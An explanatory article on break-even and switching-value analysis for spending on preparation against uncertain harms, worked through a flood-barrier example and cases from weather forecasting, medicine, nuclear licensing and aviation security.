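# Break-even analysis for preparation spending

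## The choice between preparing and doing nothing

Break-even analysis for preparation spending is a way to test a decision to pay now for protection against a harm that may never come. A town considering flood barriers faces such a decision, as does an airline considering a second barrier in front of the cockpit. Besides the price, the case for spending usually rests on three estimates: how likely the harm is, how much damage it would do, and what share of the damage the preparation would avert. The analyst holds two of these estimates fixed and works out how far the third could fall before doing nothing became the better choice. The break-even value is the value at which the two choices are equally good.

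The method is part of cost-benefit analysis, which values the good and bad effects of a policy in money and compares the totals. The US Department of Homeland Security's lexicon of risk terms (DHS, 2010) gives a typical use. Analysts find that a proposed security policy would have to cut the probability of attack a hundredfold for its benefits to equal its costs. Officials judge that unlikely and reject the policy without knowing, or needing to know, how much it would actually have cut the probability.

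In business textbooks, a company's break-even point is the number of units it must sell before its revenue covers its costs. A flood barrier earns no revenue, but its return is the loss it prevents, and its break-even value is a probability, a percentage or a sum of damage.

### The decision rule

Suppose that a town can spend $2 million on flood preparation that will last ten years. Its advisers put the chance of a serious flood during the decade at 10%. Such a flood would cost the unprepared town $100 million on average, and preparation would save 40% of that loss. These are invented round numbers, but they are enough to show how the choice works. Each option has a good case and a bad one:

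| | Flood (10%) | No flood (90%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $100 million | $0 | $10 million |
| Prepare | $62 million | $2 million | $8 million |

The $62 million is the $2 million of preparation plus the $60 million of damage that preparation fails to prevent. The last column holds expected values, which are averages of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. *The Green Book* (2026), the UK government's guidance for officials who appraise public spending, gives the method, which is to multiply each possible cost by its probability and add the results. For the prepared town, that is 10% of $62 million plus 90% of $2 million, or $8 million. The town would actually pay either $2 million or $62 million, and $8 million is the average it would pay if it could live through the same decade many times.

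The general rule takes four symbols. Let C be the preparation cost, p the probability of the event, L the size of the loss if nobody has prepared, and r the recovery share, meaning the fraction of the loss that preparation averts or recovers. Doing nothing has an expected cost of pL. Preparing costs C for certain, and it leaves a fraction 1 − r of the loss in place if the event occurs, so its expected cost is C + p(1 − r)L. Preparing is the cheaper option when

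C + p(1 − r)L < pL.

Multiplying out the left-hand side gives C + pL − prL. Subtracting pL from both sides and rearranging leaves the decision rule:

prL > C.

The product prL is the expected loss avoided. For the town it is 0.10 × 0.40 × $100 million, or $4 million, and preparing costs $2 million. The benefit-cost ratio is therefore $4 million / $2 million, or 2. The net benefit is $4 million − $2 million, or $2 million, which is also the difference between the two expected costs in the table.

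Even with a ratio of 2, the town will probably not get its money back. There is a 90% chance that the decade passes without a serious flood and the $2 million brings no visible benefit, and a 10% chance that the spending saves $40 million. A decade without a serious flood would be poor evidence that the town chose badly, because that was always the most likely result.

The rule also assumes a risk-neutral decision maker, one who gives a large loss no more weight than its expected value. Richardson, in *Predictability and Economic Value*, describes such a person as concerned only with long-term average expense. Stewart and Mueller (2013), in *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*, give the usual reason for applying this standard to governments, which is that a government or a large corporation can absorb a large loss that could bankrupt or kill an individual. The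 US Office of Management and Budget accordingly requires cost-benefit analyses to use expected values.

That argument is stronger for a national treasury than for a town, which without outside help might take a generation to recover from a $100 million loss. A risk-averse town, which gives extra weight to large losses, would sometimes prepare even when prL was slightly less than C, because preparation makes the worst outcome less bad. Risk neutrality is the simpler starting point, so the running example assumes it.

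People in several fields make this calculation under different names. Meteorologists call it the cost-loss model, which Richardson uses to work out what a weather forecast is worth to different users. Physicians speak of a therapeutic threshold, the probability of disease at which treating and not treating are equally good. Jacobs, Keter and colleagues (2023) point out in *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* that the approach is not unique to medicine. American regulators use the terms "threshold" and "break-even" analysis, which appear in budget office guidance quoted in the National Academies' *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks* (2018). British officials calculate "switching values", and security analysts mostly say "break-even".

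### What the four inputs mean

The preparation cost C is everything that anyone spends on preparing, whether or not the event occurs. The evidence for C is the most ordinary of the four, consisting of price lists, contracts and budgets, but C is still easy to underestimate. The US air marshal service, which puts armed officers on passenger flights, had a budget of $950 million in 2011. Stewart and Mueller add about $250 million for the seats that airlines must give the marshals for free, which brings their total to $1.2 billion a year.

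The cost must also cover the same period as the probability. A second cockpit barrier costs about $30,000 per aircraft, or about $200 million for the whole American fleet after rounding up. Stewart and Mueller spread that sum over the 20-year life of an aircraft at 3% interest. This gives $13.5 million a year, which they can use with a yearly probability of attack. The town's $2 million likewise has to include ten years of upkeep.

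The probability p is the chance that the event occurs within the period the preparation covers. For floods, scientists estimate it from long records of river measurements. The US Geological Survey (USGS) operates more than 7,500 streamgages, stations that record the height and flow of a river. Its scientists use the highest flow of each year at a gauge to estimate how often a flood of a given size will come, according to the USGS article *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row*. A "100-year flood" has a 1% chance of being equalled or exceeded in any single year.

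Yearly chances accumulate. Over a 30-year mortgage, a house on the 100-year floodplain has a 26% chance of flooding at least once. Over ten years the figure is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%, so the town's 10% is close to the risk of a 100-year flood over the life of its preparation. (The rule ignores the possibility of two such floods in the decade. At 1% a year that has a probability of about 0.4%, so little is lost.)

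Even a long flood record leaves uncertainty about the size of rare floods. USGS is 90% confident that the 100-year flood on the Big Piney River in Missouri would reach between 20.6 and 22.85 feet. A difference of more than two feet can decide whether water comes over a barrier. Changes in land use and climate also shift the odds, so an old estimate of the 100-year flood may no longer be accurate. No instrument records terrorism risk the way a streamgage records river levels. Attackers may adapt to defences, and the existing statistical methods rely heavily on expert judgement.

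The size of loss L is the average loss if the event occurs and nothing has been prepared. It is an average because events of the same kind cause different losses. The town's $100 million could be the average for floods that cost $50 million four times in five and $300 million one time in five. Preparing nothing means continuing present arrangements, including any drains, pumps and fire crews the town already has. The UK government calls this baseline "business as usual" and requires officials to keep it on the shortlist as the benchmark for every other option.

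Evidence about losses comes mainly from past events and models built on them. Stewart and Mueller start with the attacks of September 11, 2001, which they estimate cost up to $200 billion in total, including lost economic output. They halve that figure to get an upper bound of $100 billion for one aircraft, because two aircraft did most of the damage. They take their lower bound from the attack on the Pentagon, which cost perhaps $10 billion in total, and settle on an average of $50 billion. The bounds differ by a factor of ten, even though this kind of attack has a well-documented precedent.

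The recovery share r is the fraction of the loss that preparation averts or recovers, compared with doing nothing. A barrier that keeps out 40% of floods entirely and a warning system that cuts the damage of every flood by 40% have the same r and the same expected saving. Evidence for r is often limited because no one can observe the same flood in the same town both with and without the preparation. Analysts rely instead on engineering models, trials, the past performance of similar measures and expert opinion.

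The baseline matters for r as much as for L. Stewart and Mueller estimate that existing security, from intelligence work to the locked cockpit door, would foil 93% of hijackings. They assume that a second barrier would stop 75% of the hijackers who got past these defences, which raises the total to about 98%. The barrier's effect is therefore 75% if the analysis starts from the probability of a hijacking that would beat the existing defences, but 5 percentage points if it starts from the probability of an attempt. Using the 5 points with the first probability would count the existing defences twice and greatly understate the barrier's effect.

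The running example leaves out timing. The town pays at the start, but the flood may not come until the ninth year, and economists give later benefits less weight. The UK government discounts most benefits by 3.5% a year over the first 30 years, so £1,000 in year five counts as £842 today. If the flood were equally likely in every year of the decade, that rate would reduce the town's $4 million to about $3.3 million and its ratio to about 1.7. For simplicity, the $100 million is best read as already discounted.

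### Working backwards from the decision

The four numbers are not equally reliable. If they were, the town would have little reason to do more than multiply three of them and compare the result with the fourth. The town can get a price from contractors, but the 10% is a statistical estimate, the $100 million depends on which streets the water reaches, and the 40% may be little more than an engineer's opinion. It therefore makes sense to start from the price and work out what the other three numbers would have to be to justify the decision.

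The price of preparing is only relatively certain. The UK government warns that projects typically cost more, take longer and bring smaller benefits than officials expect. It tells officials to correct for this "optimism bias" at the outset, using their organisation's record of past errors where there is one. A break-even calculation that starts from an uncorrected quote will make preparation look like a safer choice than it is.

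Working backwards may also give people a question they are better able to answer. An early example is the dispute over whether to dam or preserve Hells Canyon, a gorge on the Snake River in the north-western United States. In *Evaluating Benefits of Environmental Resources with Special Application to the Hells Canyon*, Krutilla and Cicchetti (1972) estimated the dam's present value at about $13.8 million, on their preferred assumptions. The value of an untouched canyon was much harder to estimate, so they asked how large it would need to be to match the dam's. They expected the benefits of preservation to grow as more people sought out wild places, and calculated that each dollar of benefit in the first year implied a present value of about $172 over the long run. Dividing $13.8 million by $172 showed that preservation would need to provide roughly $80,000 of benefits in the first year.

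Krutilla and Cicchetti then added up the value of the fishing, boating and hunting that surveys suggested Hells Canyon would support, and got $895,000. They had assigned the values themselves, such as $5 for a day on the river and $25 for a day of hunting big game. Those values were open to dispute, but they would have had to be too high by a factor of eleven to change the answer, so Krutilla and Cicchetti stopped there, without trying to value the canyon's rare geology and wildlife. The same reasoning applies directly to preparing for a disaster.

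Regulators face the same difficulty when part of a benefit has no price. *The Limits of Quantification* (Sunstein, 2014) discusses a rule requiring rear-view cameras in new cars. The US Department of Transportation expected the rule to cost between $546 million and $620 million but could put a dollar value on only $265 million to $396 million of the benefits. It went ahead anyway, citing among other things the anguish of parents who reverse over their own children. Nobody can say precisely what preventing that anguish is worth. Sunstein, a legal scholar who had run the White House office that reviews federal regulations, proposes that agencies in this position ask how high the benefits would have to be to justify the rule. On most reasonable assumptions the shortfall was at least $200 million, so officials could at least debate whether the unpriced benefits were worth that much.

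The method also divides the work between analyst and decision maker. Stewart and Mueller calculate the lowest probability of attack that would justify each security measure, and leave the responsible official, with expert advice, to judge whether the actual probability is higher. They add that if the probability were well known, one could instead solve for the smallest reduction in risk that would justify the measure.

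The break-even question becomes easier to answer the further the threshold lies from any plausible estimate. If the estimated value of recreation in Hells Canyon had been $90,000 instead of $895,000, the decision would have depended on how much a day's fishing is worth, and Krutilla and Cicchetti would have had to settle that dispute.

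## Calculating the break-even value of each input

At the break-even point, the expected loss avoided is exactly equal to the preparation cost. The decision rule prL > C becomes an equation:

prL = C.

Dividing both sides by everything on the left except one input gives the break-even value of that input, marked here with an asterisk. For the probability, dividing by rL gives p* = C/(rL). With the town's figures this is $2 million / (0.40 × $100 million), or 5%. The same step gives the other values:

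| Input | Town's estimate | Formula | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 10% | p* = C/(rL) | 5% |
| Recovery share | 40% | r* = C/(pL) | 20% |
| Size of loss | $100 million | L* = C/(pr) | $50 million |
| Preparation cost | $2 million | C* = prL | $4 million |

The values for probability, recovery share and loss are minimums. The $4 million is the most the town could pay before doing nothing became the better choice.

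None of the formulas contains the input it solves for, so the town can calculate p* before anyone has estimated the chance of a flood. This is why Stewart and Mueller could apply the method to attacks on aircraft. The town needs the estimate only to compare it with p*. Preparing would break even if the chance of a flood were 5% over ten years, or about 1 in 195 in any given year. The town's advisers think the risk is about twice that.

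### The Treasury's worked example

Most real appraisals have more terms than the town's, but the procedure is the same. HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026), a companion to the Green Book, demonstrates it on an invented project called Option Willow, which would improve a public service over five years. Willow's discounted benefits are £3,540,000. Its initial investment is £2,000,000, and its wages, equipment and environmental costs add another £958,000.

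To find how expensive the investment could become, HM Treasury writes out the project's net benefit and sets it to zero:

0 = £3,540,000 − (initial investment + £958,000).

The switching value of the initial investment is therefore £3,540,000 − £958,000, or £2,582,000. The investment could overrun by £582,000, or 29%, before Willow stopped being worthwhile. That £582,000 is also Willow's net benefit at the planned price, because each extra pound of cost reduces the net benefit by a pound. Likewise, the town's net benefit is $2 million, the difference between its $4 million ceiling and the $2 million price.

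The investment is made at the start, so its present value equals the amount spent. For a cost in year four, the analyst would have to convert the answer back into that year's prices. Officials can also find a switching value by trial and error, changing one spreadsheet cell until the net benefit reaches zero. This is often easier when an input affects many years of costs and benefits.

HM Treasury calculates a switching value only for the initial investment, but its figures are enough to calculate others. Willow's net benefit would also reach zero if its benefits fell by £582,000, or only 16% of their total. Equipment is a much smaller item, and a 20% rise in its cost reduces the net benefit by £75,000. Equipment costs would therefore have to rise by about 155% to cancel the net benefit.

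### Why the town's margins are equal

These percentages are margins. Development Asia's *Sensitivity and risk analysis* (2014), a set of training slides, gives the usual formula as (switching value − estimate)/estimate. For the town's probability, this is (5% − 10%)/10%, or −50%, so the margin is 50%. The recovery share can fall from 40% to 20% and the loss from $100 million to $50 million, so their margins are also 50%.

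The equality does not depend on the numbers chosen for the example. Dividing each break-even value by its estimate gives the same fraction every time:

p*/p = r*/r = L*/L = C/(prL).

The expected loss avoided, prL, is the product of three inputs, so halving any one of them halves it. Each input therefore has the same margin, 1 − C/(prL), which is the fraction it could fall before break-even if the other two stayed fixed. This margin depends only on the benefit-cost ratio, prL/C. A ratio of 1.25 gives a margin of 20% on all three inputs, a ratio of 4 gives 75%, and a ratio of 10 gives 90%. At a ratio of 2, any one input could fall by 50% or the preparation cost could rise by 100%, and both changes are a factor of two.

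This result is easy to miss because analysts often use margins to rank inputs. The World Bank's *Economic Analysis of Investment Operations* suggests listing the important inputs in order of their switching values, with the most sensitive at the top. In its irrigation example, crop yield comes first because a fall of more than 25% would make the project a net loss, while construction costs could rise by 40% before that happened. On such a list, the town's three inputs would tie, so officials could learn from it only that the benefit-cost ratio is 2, which they already knew, and not which estimate to worry about.

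Only the uncertainty about each estimate can separate them. Suppose that hydrologists put the flood probability between 7% and 14%, and that damage models put the loss between $60 million and $170 million. The engineers admit that the recovery share could be anything from 10% to 60%. All three inputs have a margin of 50%, but the recovery share is the only one that could plausibly be below its break-even value. (Each margin also assumes that the other estimates are correct, and smaller errors in two of them could together reverse the decision.)

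The World Bank similarly warns that the 25% margin on crop yield in its own example is of limited use unless the analyst knows whether such a shortfall is likely. It uses the prices of oranges and urea, a fertiliser, between 1970 and 1993 to show that some inputs vary much more than others. Orange prices averaged $520 a tonne, and three-quarters of them were between $450 and $550. Urea prices ranged from $70 to $770. A 10% change either way would cover most of the recorded orange prices but only a quarter of the urea prices.

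ATAP's *Step 11*, Australian guidance on transport projects, tells analysts to test each input over a range of plausible values. For road schemes, it suggests varying total traffic by 10% to 20% and the expected change in crash rates by 50%. If a scheme would break even with either input 30% below its estimate, it would still be worthwhile with traffic 20% below its estimate, but not with the crash reduction 50% below.

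A margin also depends on how the analyst expresses the input. The town's engineers could report the share of damage that remains after preparation, 60%, instead of the 40% recovered. The break-even value would then be 80%, which is a third higher than 60%. The margin would be 33% instead of 50%, even though the judgement about the barriers would be the same.

### Thresholds above 100%

If preparation cost $12 million instead of $2 million, the required recovery share would be $12 million / (0.10 × $100 million), or 120%. This is impossible because even a perfect barrier would avoid an expected loss of only pL, or $10 million. A better design could not justify the price by itself.

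The required probability has the same limit of 100%, and it exceeds that limit whenever C is greater than rL. If preparation cost $50 million, the town would be better off not preparing even if it knew the flood was coming, because preparation would save only $40 million. The size of the loss has no such limit, though in practice it cannot be much more than the value of everything the water could damage or interrupt.

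If an input's break-even value is impossible, correcting that input alone cannot justify the spending, but correcting another might. At $12 million the required probability is 30%, so the spending could still make sense if the advisers had badly underestimated the risk of a flood. Anyone defending it would have to argue that a flood is more likely or would cause a larger loss, not just that the barriers work better.

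The American nuclear industry uses the limit on the recovery share to save work. Operators seeking to renew a plant's licence generally have to consider measures against severe accidents if earlier environmental reviews have not. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI, 2005), an industry body, advises them to start by estimating the expected cost of such accidents over another 20 years of operation, including radiation doses, property damage, clean-up and replacement electricity. In its example the total is $440,461, which it doubles to $880,922 to allow for external events such as earthquakes.

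This ceiling is the benefit of a measure that removed all of the risk, so an operator can reject anything more expensive without estimating how much risk it would remove. NEI gives the example of an additional, buried source of off-site power. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *National Environmental Policy Act Cost-Benefit Analysis Guidance*, hardware changes can cost from several hundred thousand to a few million dollars, while simple changes to procedures cost tens of thousands. A plant with a ceiling of $880,922 could therefore reject many hardware changes immediately but would have to look more closely at most changes to procedures.

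The ceiling varies between plants. The *Beaver Valley Power Station Units 1 & 2 License Renewal Application* values eliminating all core damage risk at $5,120,856 over 20 years, almost six times the figure in NEI's example. The screening also depends on an accurate estimate of pL. If severe accidents were ten times as frequent as an operator believed, the ceiling would be ten times as high, and some of the rejected measures might have been worth buying.

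The 100% limit applies to a probability but not to a frequency. *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending* (Mueller and Stewart, 2014) calculates how many attacks a year would justify the growth in American domestic counterterrorism spending after September 2001, which it puts at $75 billion a year. The paper assumes that the extra spending halves the risk. If each attack cost $500 million, roughly the paper's estimate for the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, the break-even frequency is $75 billion / (0.5 × $500 million), or 300 attacks a year in the absence of any security measures. Unlike a probability of 300, a frequency of 300 a year is possible in principle, so rejecting it requires evidence about how often terrorists would attack.

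### When the inputs are not simply multiplied

The town's margins are equal because its model contains only a product and a price. Suppose instead that the flood barriers are panels stored in a warehouse, and that the town pays a deployment cost D to put them up and run the pumps if a flood arrives. (For simplicity, there are no false alarms.) Suppose also that preparation brings a side benefit b whether or not there is a flood. *Cost-benefit analysis of airport security* (Stewart and Mueller, 2014) includes such a benefit, with less crime and a better experience for passengers as examples.

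The expected cost of preparing is now C − b + p[D + (1 − r)L]. Preparing is the cheaper option when this is less than pL, which simplifies to

p(rL − D) + b > C.

Replacing the inequality with an equals sign and solving for each input gives

p* = (C − b)/(rL − D),

r* = [(C − b)/p + D]/L,

L* = [(C − b)/p + D]/r.

These formulas assume that rL is greater than D. Otherwise the panels would cost more to put up than they saved, and the town would do better to leave them in the warehouse. With a deployment cost of $10 million and no side benefit, the results are:

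| Input | Estimate | Break-even value without D | Break-even value with D = $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 10% | 5% (margin 50%) | 6.7% (margin 33%) |
| Recovery share | 40% | 20% (margin 50%) | 30% (margin 25%) |
| Size of loss | $100 million | $50 million (margin 50%) | $75 million (margin 25%) |

All the margins are smaller because preparing has become more expensive, but the probability now has the widest margin. If floods are less likely than the town thinks, the barriers will prevent less damage, but the town will also pay to deploy them less often. If the barriers work less well than expected, the town still pays the full $10 million every time it puts them up. The recovery share and the size of loss have the same margin because they appear in the rule only as the product rL.

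The World Bank's handbook gives an example with the same structure, an invented sugar estate. Each hectare earns its yield multiplied by the price net of costs that vary with yield, minus $750 in other costs. A 10% fall in the area harvested reduces the annual return by 10%, because the estate no longer pays the $750 for each lost hectare. A 10% fall in yield reduces the return by 13%, because the estate still pays that cost on every hectare. The area can therefore fall by a larger percentage than the yield before the estate reaches break-even, although the formula multiplies the two together.

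A side benefit, by contrast, lowers the break-even values. If the town's preparation had no deployment cost but provided $500,000 of other benefits, such as a riverside path on top of a flood wall, flood protection would have to justify only the remaining $1.5 million. The break-even values would fall to 3.75%, 15% and $37.5 million. The margins would still be equal, but wider, at 62.5%. If the side benefit were worth more than $2 million, the wall would be worth building at any flood probability, even zero.

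Side effects can also be harmful, which makes b negative and raises every threshold. Stewart and Mueller point out that extra searches at airports delay passengers and can deter some people from flying, harms that the price of the security equipment does not include.

Margins also become unequal when an analyst divides the loss into parts. Suppose that the $100 million consists of $70 million of damage to buildings and $30 million of lost business. In the basic model, preparing is justified if the total loss is at least $50 million. If the estimate for lost business stays the same, the estimate for buildings could fall to $20 million, a margin of 71%, before preparing only breaks even. The estimate for lost business has no break-even value, because the damage to buildings would justify preparing even if no business were lost. Officials could therefore disagree about the $30 million and still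 agree on the decision.

Sometimes a project has to be compared with another project as well as with doing nothing. The UK government requires officials to calculate switching values for their preferred option, and suggests asking at what value it would become less attractive than another option on the shortlist. Suppose the town could buy a flood warning system for $500,000 that would recover 20% of the loss, instead of the $2 million preparation that would recover 40%. The preparation costs an extra $1.5 million and recovers an extra $20 million if a flood comes, so it is the better choice only if the probability of a flood is above $1.5 million / $20 million, or 7.5%. At a probability of 6%, the preparation would still be better than doing nothing, but the warning system would be better than either.

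## How likely the event must be

The break-even probability, C/(rL), depends only on what preparing costs and what it would save. Someone who faces the same choice repeatedly can therefore calculate it once and compare it with each new estimate of the risk. Weather forecasts provide a new estimate every day, and meteorologists have used the threshold this way since the 1950s.

### Weather forecasts

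Suppose that a fruit grower can spend $10,000 tonight to protect a $100,000 crop from frost. Carter (1972), in *Weather Forecasts, Users' Economic Expenses and Decision Strategies*, sets out a rule that the meteorologists Thompson and Brier published in 1955. The grower should protect the crop if the probability of frost is above C/L, the cost of protection divided by the value of the crop, and leave it unprotected if the probability is lower. Here C/L is 10%. Over many such nights, the rule minimizes the combined cost of protection and lost crops.

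This model, called the cost-loss model, omits the recovery share because it assumes that protection averts the whole loss. If the grower's heaters saved only half the crop, r would be 0.5 and the threshold would be 20%. Meteorologists have mostly kept the simpler version. In *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, Stephenson (2025) traces its use in valuing forecasts back to Murphy's studies of 1966 and 1977, and takes a cost-loss ratio of 1/10 as typical for people who use weather warnings.

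Because the ratio differs between users, a forecast of "frost" or "no frost" cannot suit them all. Carter assumes that forecasters predict whichever outcome is more likely, which amounts to a 50% threshold for everyone. On a night with a 30% chance of frost, they would predict no frost, and a grower who relied on them would save $10,000 but face an expected loss of $30,000. If they published the probability instead, the grower could apply her own threshold.

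A grower who could not survive two bad nights may not last long enough to benefit from a rule that works in the long run. Carter notes that an operator with little capital may want to protect more often than the rule recommends, to avoid a ruinous series of losses. Stephenson gives an example of how expensive this caution can be. He considers a month in which each day has a 1 in 30 chance of a hazard such as a freeze. With the grower's costs, never protecting would lose her $100,000 a month on average. By his formulas, using an imperfect forecast with a 10% threshold would reduce this average loss to about $81,000, with false alarms on 8% of frost-free days.

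To limit her losses in an unusually bad month, she would have to accept false alarms on 23% of those days, which means protecting whenever the probability of frost is above about 3.5%. Her average expense would then be about $99,000, so guarding against bad months would use up almost everything she gained from the forecast.

Many people do not follow the rule even roughly. In *Understanding the Use of Forecast Uncertainty Information in Decision Making*, Morss, Lazo and Demuth report on a survey of about 1,500 Americans in November 2006. They asked each person to imagine either managing a reservoir that would flood a town after four inches of rain or growing fruit that a frost would ruin. The flood or frost would cost $100,000. Protection cost $10,000 for about half the respondents and $20,000 for the rest, so the break-even probabilities were 10% and 20%. Everyone saw nine forecasts in random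 order, including four that put the chance of damage at 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%.

People were more likely to buy protection as the chance rose, but many did nothing even when it was far above the threshold. At a 40% chance, doing nothing had an expected cost of $40,000, at least twice the price of protection, yet 37% of the reservoir managers and 25% of the fruit growers did nothing. These figures leave out 183 people who refused protection under every forecast and 49 who always bought it, because Morss and colleagues suspected that these people had misunderstood the task. Including them would raise the overall share who did nothing at 40% from about 31% to about 38%. A smaller group, 7%, was more cautious than the rule and bought protection at every stated probability, even 5%.

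Doubling the price should have doubled the threshold, but the two groups bought protection about equally often. Morss and colleagues point out that each person saw only one price and had no real money at stake, and either could explain the result. The respondents seemed to understand that forecasts are uncertain. When the forecast gave only a low of 33°F, one degree above freezing, 72% of the growers paid for protection. They apparently considered the chance of frost without weighing it against the cost, so a forecaster who publishes probabilities cannot assume that the public will act on them at the right threshold.

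### Treating a patient who may not be ill

Doctors face a similar choice when they must decide whether to treat a patient who may have a disease and no further test is available. In 1975 the physicians Pauker and Kassirer worked out how probable the disease must be for treatment to do more good than harm. This threshold changes if the doctor can order another test. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives their definitions of benefit and harm. The benefit B is how much better off a patient with the disease would be with treatment than without it, and the harm H is how much worse off treatment would leave a patient who does not have the disease. Both are differences in utility, a score for how good an outcome is.

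If the probability of disease is p, treatment has an expected benefit of pB and an expected harm of (1 − p)H. Setting the two equal and solving for p gives

p* = H/(B + H) = 1/(1 + B/H).

If the treatment would help a sick patient nine times as much as it would hurt a healthy one, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%.

The preparation cost C corresponds to H, the harm of treating a healthy patient, because the town loses its $2 million if it prepares and no flood comes. If the flood does come, preparing saves rL but still costs C, so B is rL − C. B + H is therefore rL, and H/(B + H) becomes C/(rL). For the town, H is $2 million and B is $38 million, so the threshold is 2/40, or 5%, as before.

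B is the net benefit, which is the avoided damage minus the cost of preparation. If the town used the full $40 million of avoided damage instead, the formula would give 4.8% rather than 5%, a small error. But if preparation cost $20 million, the same mistake would give 33% rather than 50%.

Djulbegovic and colleagues also write the threshold in terms that researchers can estimate from clinical trials. The threshold is the risk of harm from treatment divided by the product of the relative risk reduction and the morbidity. The relative risk reduction is the share of bad outcomes that treatment prevents, so it corresponds to r. The morbidity is the chance that an untreated patient with the disease has a bad outcome, and it takes the place of L.

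A hypothetical drug causes serious bleeding in 2% of patients. It also halves the risk of a dangerous blood clot, which 20% of untreated patients with the disease would suffer. If a bleed and a clot are equally bad, the drug is worth taking when the chance of having the disease is above 2% / (0.5 × 20%), or 20%. For a patient who thinks a bleed would be twice as bad as a clot, the threshold is 40%. Two patients with the same symptoms and a 30% chance of having the disease could therefore reasonably make different choices.

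The formula gives the wrong threshold when the disease and the bad outcome are the same thing. For example, a patient who has had a clot may be deciding whether to keep taking the drug to prevent another. Multiplying the probability of another clot by the morbidity from another clot would count the same risk twice. Djulbegovic and colleagues avoid this by treating the diagnosis as certain and solving for the risk of the outcome itself. With the invented figures, the threshold is 2% / 0.5, or a 4% risk of another clot. A doctor who used 20% instead would withhold the drug from many patients it would help. The town could make a similar mistake if it multiplied the probability of a flood by a damage estimate that already averaged in the chance of no flood.

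According to Djulbegovic and colleagues, doctors have not used the threshold model widely because its answers often seem implausibly far from the thresholds doctors apply in practice. The researchers suspect that double counting is one reason for this gap. Since the correct threshold for the outcome is never higher than the one for the disease, some doctors who seem to treat too readily may be right.

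### Converting between periods

A frost forecast covers one night, but flood barriers last for years, and the town's 5% threshold applies to a whole decade. To convert it, let q be the chance of a flood in any one year, and suppose that it stays the same and that each year is independent of the others. At the threshold, the chance of ten years without a flood, (1 − q)¹⁰, is 95%. The yearly threshold is therefore

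q = 1 − 0.95^(1/10) = 0.51%.

A yearly flood risk of 1% is almost twice the yearly equivalent of the town's ten-year threshold of 5%. If the town compared the 1% directly with the 5%, it would wrongly conclude that preparing was a waste of money.

Dividing a 5% chance over ten years by ten gives 0.5% a year, which is close enough for most purposes. The shortcut is less accurate for larger probabilities. A 60% chance of a flood over ten years is equivalent to 8.8% a year, not 6%, because some of the decades with a flood have more than one.

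The US Army Corps of Engineers had put the probability of the flood that struck New Orleans in 2005 at 0.33% a year. Posner (2008), in *Public policy towards catastrophe*, converts this to almost 10% over thirty years.

### Attacks on aircraft

Stewart and Mueller calculate how likely a repeat of the September 11 attacks must be each year for each of three measures to justify its cost: secondary cockpit barriers, air marshals and a federal programme that lets volunteer pilots carry guns. They divide each measure's annual cost by the product of the average loss, $50 billion, and the additional share of hijackings the measure would stop. They estimate these shares by treating aviation security as a series of independent chances to foil a plot.

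| Measure | Annual cost | Additional share of hijackings stopped | Break-even attack rate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secondary barriers | $13.5 million | 5% | 0.5% a year | 0.1% to 4.5% |
| Armed pilots | $22 million | 2% | About 2% a year | 0.6% to 22% |
| Air marshals | $1.2 billion | 1% | 240% a year | 60% to 1,200% |

The barriers break even at $13.5 million / (0.05 × $50 billion), or about one attack every 200 years. The ranges cover losses from $10 billion to $100 billion and Stewart and Mueller's low and high estimates of each measure's effect. The table omits the low estimate for air marshals because it rounds to zero, and no attack rate could justify a measure with no effect. Even the highest threshold for the barriers is far below the lowest for the marshals, so officials who disagreed about the threat could still agree that the barriers were the better purchase.

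The 240% is a frequency, meaning an expected 2.4 attacks a year, each causing its own loss. For rare events, frequency and probability are nearly equal, so an expected 0.005 attacks a year is almost the same as a 0.5% chance of one. They differ at higher rates. If attacks came at random at an average of 2.4 a year, the chance of at least one in any year would be about 91%. Using 91% in the decision rule would be a mistake because it would ignore the losses from every attack after the first.

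Rounding also affects the break-even rate. Stewart and Mueller's best estimate is that air marshals stop an additional 0.6% of hijackings, which they round to 1% in their table of results. At 0.6%, the break-even rate is 4 attacks a year instead of 2.4.

Stewart and Mueller describe their thresholds as rates of "otherwise successful" attacks. But the shares in the table are of all hijacking plots, so the thresholds are best read as rates of attempts.

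If we count only hijackings that would beat the other defences, a much lower rate can justify the spending. If the barriers stop 75% of these hijackings, they break even at $13.5 million / (0.75 × $50 billion), or about one in 2,800 years. Stewart and Mueller assume that marshals would stop 10%, which gives a threshold of 0.24 a year, or about one every four years. Comparing the number of successful hijackings with 2.4 a year would hold the marshals to a standard ten times too strict. They would still struggle to meet the correct one. Stewart and Mueller report that marshals had made several dozen arrests since 2001, none related to terrorism.

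The threshold for a whole programme may also be very different from the threshold for its last few hundred million dollars. Stewart and Mueller consider a package that installs the barriers, doubles the budget for armed pilots and cuts spending on air marshals by three-quarters. It would cost $357.5 million a year and break even if the yearly chance of an attack were 12%, or one attack every eight years. Restoring the $900 million cut from the marshals' budget would increase the share of hijackings stopped by only 0.1 percentage points, so that spending would break even only if there were 18 attempts a year.

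### Inferring a probability from spending

Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, applied the same division to money the government was already spending. In his 2004 book *Catastrophe*, he considers a bioterrorist attack that kills 100 million Americans. According to *What is Richard Posner So Afraid Of?*, Reason's report on a talk he gave about the book, he valued each life at $7 million and added $300 trillion for pain and suffering, for a total loss of $1 quadrillion. The government was spending about $2 billion a year to prevent such an attack. Dividing the spending by the loss gives a break-even probability of 1 in 500,000 a year. Posner thought the real probability was much higher and concluded that the government was spending too little.

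He called this method inverse cost-benefit analysis. In this report's notation, he calculated C/L, which is the break-even probability only if r = 1, so he was assuming that $2 billion a year would prevent the entire loss. If it prevented 1% of the expected loss, the break-even probability would be $2 billion / (0.01 × $1 quadrillion), or 1 in 5,000.

This difference could change the conclusion. In *The Big One*, a review of Posner's book, Parson (2007) guesses that the annual probability is between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. Every figure in that range is far above 1 in 500,000, but the lower end is below 1 in 5,000. If the true probability were 1 in 10,000, the existing programme would have to prevent at least 2% of the expected loss to be worth its cost.

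The argument also does not show that the government should spend more. If the real probability is well above the implied one, even after allowing for r, then the existing $2 billion is well spent, but the next billion might achieve a great deal or almost nothing.

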